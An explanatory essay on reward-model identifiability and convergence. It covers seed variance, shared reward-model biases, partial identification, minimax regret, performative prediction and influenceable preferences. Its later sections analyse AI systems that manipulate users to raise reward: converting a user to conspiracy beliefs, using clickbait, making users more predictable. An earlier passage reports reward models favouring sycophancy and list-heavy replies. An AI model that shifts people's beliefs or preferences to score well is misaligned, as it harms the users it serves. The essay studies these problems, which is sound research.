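Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it picks the response that people prefer or that matches an answer key. Two reward models that are each right on 70% of pairs could disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs, if they make the same mistakes, to 60% of them, if their mistakes never overlap.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the starting network, the data and the settings. The table compares the scores of their best reward model from each of two starting networks, both trained on the same combined dataset. The test usually requires picking the one good response out of four.

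| Domain | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six domains | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| Staying on topic | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| Questions with several right answers | 87.6 | 76.4 |

The averages are almost equal, but one model is about ten points better at mathematics and the other about ten points better at safety. Some of this may come from the settings, since the researchers picked the best run for each network. Benchmark accuracy can also be a poor guide to what happens in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to its own prompts and the chatbot's responses, which may be quite unlike those in the benchmark.

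Reward models can diverge even when their starting networks have the same design. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) described the general problem and tested for it by retraining a model after changing only an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed. The training procedure is underspecified if the resulting models perform equally well on ordinary test data but differently elsewhere.

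Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied this idea to reward models. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. From each language model they trained five reward models, again varying only the seed. To make scores comparable between models, they added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which fixed the free constant for each prompt.

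At the largest size, the 25 reward models averaged 69.2% accuracy at identifying the more helpful chatbot reply, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. That alone might be harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good, but reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top response markedly lower than those from the same run did. Reinforcement learning on a summarisation task increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak.

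Random seeds still affect reward models in newer work. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring layers with identical settings on about 50,000 comparisons. The variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about two points. The preferred response's margin over the rejected one also varied, so the layers differed by more than a constant added to every score.

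However, all ten layers shared one frozen network. A scoring layer trained on fixed features has a single best solution if the features vary enough, so with longer training the layers should have converged on the same solution. Banerjee and colleagues trained them for only half a pass through the data, which probably explains much of the spread.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained a reward model with five seeds and found that the instability was mainly on the RewardBench 2 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reported variance on these questions was 0.072 across seeds and 0.008 when the seed stayed the same. Malik and colleagues' results also varied most on these questions. With the same combined data, scores ranged from 54.1 to 87.6 across starting networks of similar size. These questions resemble the one-word prompts because ordinary preference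 data contain few comparisons between answers such as "red" and "green".

### When reward models agree and are wrong

If two reward models predict different choices for the same pair, at least one is wrong, so an engineer knows where more votes would be useful. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because both models may make the same mistake.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs can generalize from the same preference data in the same wrong way. They combined five such models, and the combination usually did better than a single model because when one model scored a bad response too highly, the others tended to offset the error. But after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's replies were lists, both with the combined score and with three of the five models individually. Only about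 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones.

Shared mistakes can also come from the comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models favour long responses because length often accompanies thoroughness in the training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy, a preference for responses that agree with the user, and found it in all of them, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

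Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a consensus. They studied language models that judge pairs of responses directly, which are not quite the same as reward models that output scores. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

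judges. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.206, this is 3.5. Three more capable judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models therefore did little to make the errors independent. Mixing the strongest judges with weaker ones helped more. This measure describes the uncertainty of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

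Different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

Agreement between two reward models therefore only shows that the things that differ between them didn't change the result. Reward models that differ only in their seed can agree because they share a starting network, and those with different starting networks can agree because they were trained on the same comparisons. Neither kind of agreement shows that the comparisons measure the right thing. In the college admissions example, reward models from any starting network could agree, given enough votes, that the assistant should leave out the Pell Grant information, even though including it would be better for the students on average.

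## What convergence would mean in each case

The table shows what a learner would converge on in each of the eight cases, given unlimited data of the kind described.

| Case | Data | Assumption about the person | What stays undetermined | What unlimited data would approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in a known environment | Actions | Follows a known softmax rule | One number per state in one environment; only a constant in two that differ enough | A set of rewards, or the true reward up to a constant |
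| Unknown pattern of mistakes | Actions in every situation | None | The whole reward function | Perfect predictions of behaviour, with no particular reward |
| Comparisons of two clips | Choices between clips | Compares either rewards collected or quality of decisions | One number per state, or a constant per move | A set of rewards, which may disagree about the best policy |
| Choices that no single score produced | Win rates for the pairs shown | Follows the Bradley–Terry model | Choices on missing pairs | The best-fitting score for that mix of pairs |
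| Users who disagree | One anonymous vote each | Each has their own scores | Average utility | A ranking by Borda count |
| An evenly split vote | One forced vote each | Clicks at random without a preference | The mix of noise, division and no opinion | A 50–50 split |
| Answers that vary with the question | Choices, prices and ratings | Has one preference behind every answer | Which answer should count | An average over the wordings used |
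| Two reward models | The same comparisons | Follows the Bradley–Terry model | Scores for kinds of answer the data lack | The same predictions where there are data, perhaps not elsewhere |

### Five senses of convergence

Convergence means that some distance shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but people who say a learner has converged may mean different distances.

The most demanding standard of convergence is that the distance between the estimate and the true target shrinks to zero. This happens only if the target is identifiable, the observation model is right and the method is consistent. The taxi driver's reward meets this standard, up to a constant, when researchers observe two sufficiently different discount factors. Bradley–Terry scores meet it within a prompt if such scores exist and the comparisons connect all the answers. The three quantities behind a split vote also meet it if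 people can abstain and their repeated answers are independent.

A learner may instead converge on the feasible set. With data from one environment, it can rule out every reward function outside the set but none inside it. For Maria, the smoker whose mistakes follow an unknown pattern, the set contains every reward function, so a learner can converge on it without learning anything about what she wants. An algorithm that reports a single member of the set may still converge on one reward function, but its tie-breaking rule determines which one.

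If the observation model is wrong, the learner may approach a best-fitting score, as it does with cyclic choices and with users who disagree.

Convergence can also be measured by the quality of the learner's decisions. The distance is then the regret of its policy, which is how far the policy falls short of the best one. An optimal expert's behaviour can be enough to meet this standard in the original environment, and so can comparisons from a judge who compares options by their regret.

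Finally, independent learners may converge with each other. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons, the models converged only partly.

If two learners both approach the true target, they also approach each other and their decisions become as good as possible. The reverse doesn't hold, because two learners can agree on a wrong answer, and a learner can make good decisions in one environment with a reward function that would lead to bad ones in another.

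### Where a wrong model ends up

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The standard result for wrong models, where no parameters are right, comes from the econometrician Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Under certain conditions, the estimate still converges, and its limit is the member of the assumed family closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

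The best-fitting score of a reward model, for example, depends on the mix of questions because that mix is part of the true distribution. The theorem also requires a single closest candidate, so it covers Bradley–Terry scores only after someone fixes their zero point.

Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain how far an estimate typically falls from this limit. The usual standard error assumes that the model is correct, while a corrected version, the sandwich estimator, does not. But even the corrected error measures the distance to the best-fitting score, so collecting more data can make it as small as desired without bringing the estimate any closer to what people want.

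### One loss curve with four explanations

Engineers often watch the training loss to see whether a reward model is converging. Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C, with every pair equally common. An untrained model gives all three the same score, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. During training the loss falls to 0.510 and levels off, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. The votes could have come from any of these sources:

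| Source of the votes | What the learner has approached |
|---|---|
| One judge with scores of 1, 0 and −1 and a known sensitivity of 1 | The true scores, up to a constant |
| One judge with an unknown sensitivity | A set that includes 1, 0, −1 and 2, 0, −2 |
| People who choose A over B 93.1% of the time, B over C 93.1% and A over C 68.1% | The best-fitting score, since no score fits exactly |
| People with fixed rankings, 9% of whom put C first and value it at 100, while nobody else values any answer above 2 | A ranking with A first, although C has the highest average utility |

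Apart from sampling noise, the loss is the same in every row throughout training. When all pairs are equally common, the loss for any given scores depends only on how many comparisons each answer wins. In all four rows, A wins 80.6% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 19.4%.

A company that wants the answer most people prefer should choose A in every row, so the falling loss is also compatible with good decisions. If the company wants the highest average utility, A is the wrong choice in the last row. Two reward models trained on these votes could match exactly on A, B and C and still differ on a fourth answer that nobody compared.

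### Reporting a range instead of a point

Economists have a well-developed method, partial identification, for targets that the data don't fully determine. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as all or nothing. If weak assumptions did not single out one value, they added stronger ones until they had a single value. Researchers using partial identification start with the weakest assumptions and report every value that remains possible, then show how much each further assumption narrows the range.

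Missing data give a simple example. Suppose a company asks a random sample of its users whether they prefer A or B. Of these, 80% reply, and 60% of those who reply choose A, which is 48% of the sample. The 20% who did not reply might all prefer B or all prefer A, so the share of all users who prefer A is between 48% and 68%. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

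If the company assumes that people who don't reply have the same preferences as those who do, it concludes that exactly 60% prefer A. A weaker assumption, that at least 30% of those who don't reply prefer A, gives a range of 54% to 68%, which is still enough to establish a majority. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

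He also objects to choosing the simplest explanation among those that fit, because he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The objection applies to the tie-breaks in inverse reinforcement learning. A system that has to act can do so without such a tie-break, because choosing an action doesn't require choosing a reward function first.

### Choosing the smallest worst-case loss

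Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, turn this into a rule for reward learning. Let F be the feasible set, and let L(r, x) be the loss from output x if the true reward is r. Most existing methods pick some reward from F and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the x that minimises

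max L(r, x) over all r in F,

and report that worst-case loss along with the choice. The output can be a policy, a reward function or a number, depending on what someone wants to do with the result. If it is a policy, the loss is regret.

Suppose a travel assistant's records show that Lena has always chosen remote mountain holidays. She may go for the hiking or for the quiet, and both explanations fit her past choices equally well. This year there are three options.

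| Holiday | Value if she wants hiking | Value if she wants quiet | Regret if hiking | Regret if quiet | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hiking resort | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Small town with some trails | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Silent beach | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

An assistant that settles on the hiking explanation books the resort and risks a regret of 4, while one that settles on the quiet explanation books the beach and risks a regret of 7. The rule selects the town, with a worst-case regret of 3, although the town isn't the best choice under either explanation. If the assistant can choose at random, it can lower the worst-case expected regret to 2.4 by picking the town with probability 80% and the resort with probability 20%. It could also ask Lena why she likes the mountains, and an honest answer would bring the regret to zero.

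This differs from choosing the option with the best worst outcome. That option is the beach, whose value is never below 3. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours regret because it compares each option with the best that was achievable. He recommends it when nobody can credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities. If the assistant had good evidence that Lena was 90% likely to want hiking, the resort would have the highest expected value.

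The rule also needs a common unit for the rewards in the set. Multiplying all the values for quiet by 4 doesn't change Lena's choices between holidays under that explanation, at least if she always picks the one she values most. But the worst-case regret becomes 16 for the resort and 8 for the town, so the rule now picks the beach. Lazzati and Metelli require every reward to lie between 0 and 1. This keeps the worst case finite, but choices like Lena's could not test this assumption about the scale.

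In a simulation, Lazzati and Metelli used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a simulated person preferred one policy to another. The feedback allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have given an error of up to 1.64. The reported error is larger than the estimate, which makes clear that the range includes zero and that the feedback didn't establish which policy the person preferred.

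Under this approach, the worst-case regret would be very large for Maria, since every reward function is possible, and zero for the plain and shaped taxi rewards in the original environment. But the worst-case regret is a guarantee only if the feasible set contains the true reward, and a wrong model of the person can exclude it.

### When the system changes what people want

The cases so far assume a fixed target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose reward function depends on their state of mind, which the AI system can change. In one example, Bob would at first rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then rates seeing more at 100. Each version of Bob wants the system to follow his current preference even if his beliefs later change, so the original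 Bob wants it never to show him conspiracy theories and the believer wants it always to show them.

If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than it can get by leaving him alone.

Unlimited data could reveal both of Bob's reward functions and still not show which one should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise until a coach gets him started. The right objective may therefore be impossible to identify from the formal description alone.

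Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Using only the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, so if Bob is already a believer, the system keeps him one. This objective can also make people miserable. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and a system that served his initial ambition would push him into it anyway. Using only final preferences leaves the system free to change them. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training resembles this objective, since people judge a response after it may have already persuaded them.

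Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people but not all. A system that plans this way may still use clickbait, because it gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. Another option is to require that every version of the person prefers the system's policy to having no system, but for Bob, only doing nothing meets that requirement.

### Fitting preferences that the system produced

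If a system influences the data it is trained on, retraining it to keep up with changing preferences can settle on preferences that the system helped to create. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it.

Suppose, to restate one of their examples for a film service, that 70% of users would choose a film if the service predicted a 50% chance that they would, and that each extra percentage point in the prediction leads another 0.2% of users to choose it. A model trained on the first data predicts 70%, which raises the true share to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, which raises the share to 74.8%, and with further retraining the prediction approaches 75%. At 75%, the prediction matches the true share and retraining no longer changes it, although the service's own prediction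 caused part of that share.

Another prediction has a smaller error than the stable one. If the service predicts 83.3%, the share rises to 76.7%. The prediction is then too high, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction, because lopsided choices are easier to predict. A service that minimises prediction error on the data it produces therefore has a reason to make its users more predictable.

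Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people respond only weakly to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms that do nearly as well as the best fixed model in hindsight are stable, with no assumptions about how people respond. Stability is therefore easier to achieve, but it is weaker evidence that the system has learned what people wanted before it influenced them.

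Researchers can sometimes separate the system's influence from what was there already. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the time people spend watching a video equals a stable part s, such as the effect of its quality, plus β times the predicted time. Without regularisation, and with β between 0 and 1, retraining converges to s/(1 − β). This multiplies every s by the same factor and preserves the order of the videos if β is the same for all of them, but the order can change if β varies.

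| Video | Stable part s | Influence β | First prediction | Second prediction | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 minutes | 0.2 | 10 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Celebrity gossip | 8 minutes | 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The predictions here start from zero. For the gossip video, they rise by 8 minutes and then by 4, so β is 4/8 = 0.5 and the stable part is 8 minutes. Two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both values, which can't be determined from the final predictions alone. But Hardt shows that this calculation fails without further assumptions if the influence or the stable part changes over time. The calculation also assumes that there is a stable part to recover.

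Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study what happens if users' tastes drift towards what a model produces. Users pick their favourites from the model's outputs, and the next model trains on those favourites. If it trains on nothing else, every possible output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and users' tastes match it. If one output starts with a large enough advantage, the process converges to that output's equilibrium.

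If enough fixed reference data go into each round of training, the system has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. This is a strong form of convergence because initial preferences do not affect the result. But whoever chooses the reference data influences the equilibrium, and Wei and colleagues give an algorithm for steering it deliberately. Both results concern a mathematical model of users, so they show what feedback can do rather than how quickly real tastes drift.

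### What people would want on reflection

One response to changeable preferences is to aim for what people would want on reflection, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 with "coherent extrapolated volition". Carroll and colleagues class his proposal among objectives that give one reward function special authority. They note that choosing this function requires a value judgement, and that pursuing it can still push people away from it, as with Derek.

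Observed choices could be evidence about reflective preferences only with several further assumptions:

- There is a definite answer. Someone has to specify what counts as reflection, and the result mustn't depend on which arguments the person hears first.
- Reflection reveals or improves the person's view without replacing it with the questioner's.
- Quick choices are related to considered ones in a known way. For example, they might differ only by random slips, or by biases that researchers have measured.
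- Whatever relationship researchers find for some people and questions also holds for the rest.

An experiment could test part of this. Suppose 60% of a service's 10,000 users choose A over B. The company picks 2,000 of them at random and gives them a day and good sources to reconsider. Of the 1,200 who had chosen A, 30% switch to B, and of the 800 who had chosen B, 10% switch to A. Now 920 of the 2,000, or 46%, prefer A, so the majority prefers B.

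The considered views of the other 8,000 users are missing, so without assumptions about them, the share of all users who would prefer A after a day's thought could be anywhere from 9.2% to 89.2%. Random selection justifies using 46% as an estimate for everyone, provided the people selected all take part. But this estimates only what people would think after a day with those sources. More data of this kind would not show what they would think after a year, or with sources the company left out. The company could state that its target is users' views after a day's reflection, which would make the target measurable but less ambitious.

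### The case for a different target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They think people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, and may have no common scale for weighing some of those values against each other. Someone who can't weigh honesty against kindness may have no single reward function to recover. They consider learning a reward function suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to put everything on one scale.

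For broader systems, "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes standards that suit each system's role, so a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. The paper also criticises current training for treating judgements about a particular norm, such as whether an answer is harmless, as if they were overall preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment with pooled helpfulness and harmlessness ratings shows what can go wrong.

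Agreeing on a standard would avoid some of the problems in the table. If the standard requires an assistant to tell students about financial aid they may be eligible for, nobody has to infer from votes whether to mention the Pell Grant. The standard can also protect a minority whose strong need barely shows in a vote. Judges would have a narrower question to answer, since "Does this answer mention the aid?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Which answer do you prefer?"

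Other problems would return in a new form. Judges may still disagree about whether an answer meets a vaguer standard, such as being respectful, and training a model on their verdicts would still require an observation model. Agreement is also hard to observe, because what people would agree to in an ideal negotiation is hypothetical, much like what they would want on reflection. Inferring it from their choices would take similar assumptions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats this ideal agreement as too resource-intensive to work out each time, and proposes approximations that take fewer resources.

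An actual negotiation produces a text that everyone can read. The text's authority depends on who took part and how fair the process was, and people can examine both directly. A reward model's scores don't come with a record of the compromises behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and a company that adopted it would still have to decide what to do when the parties fail to agree.
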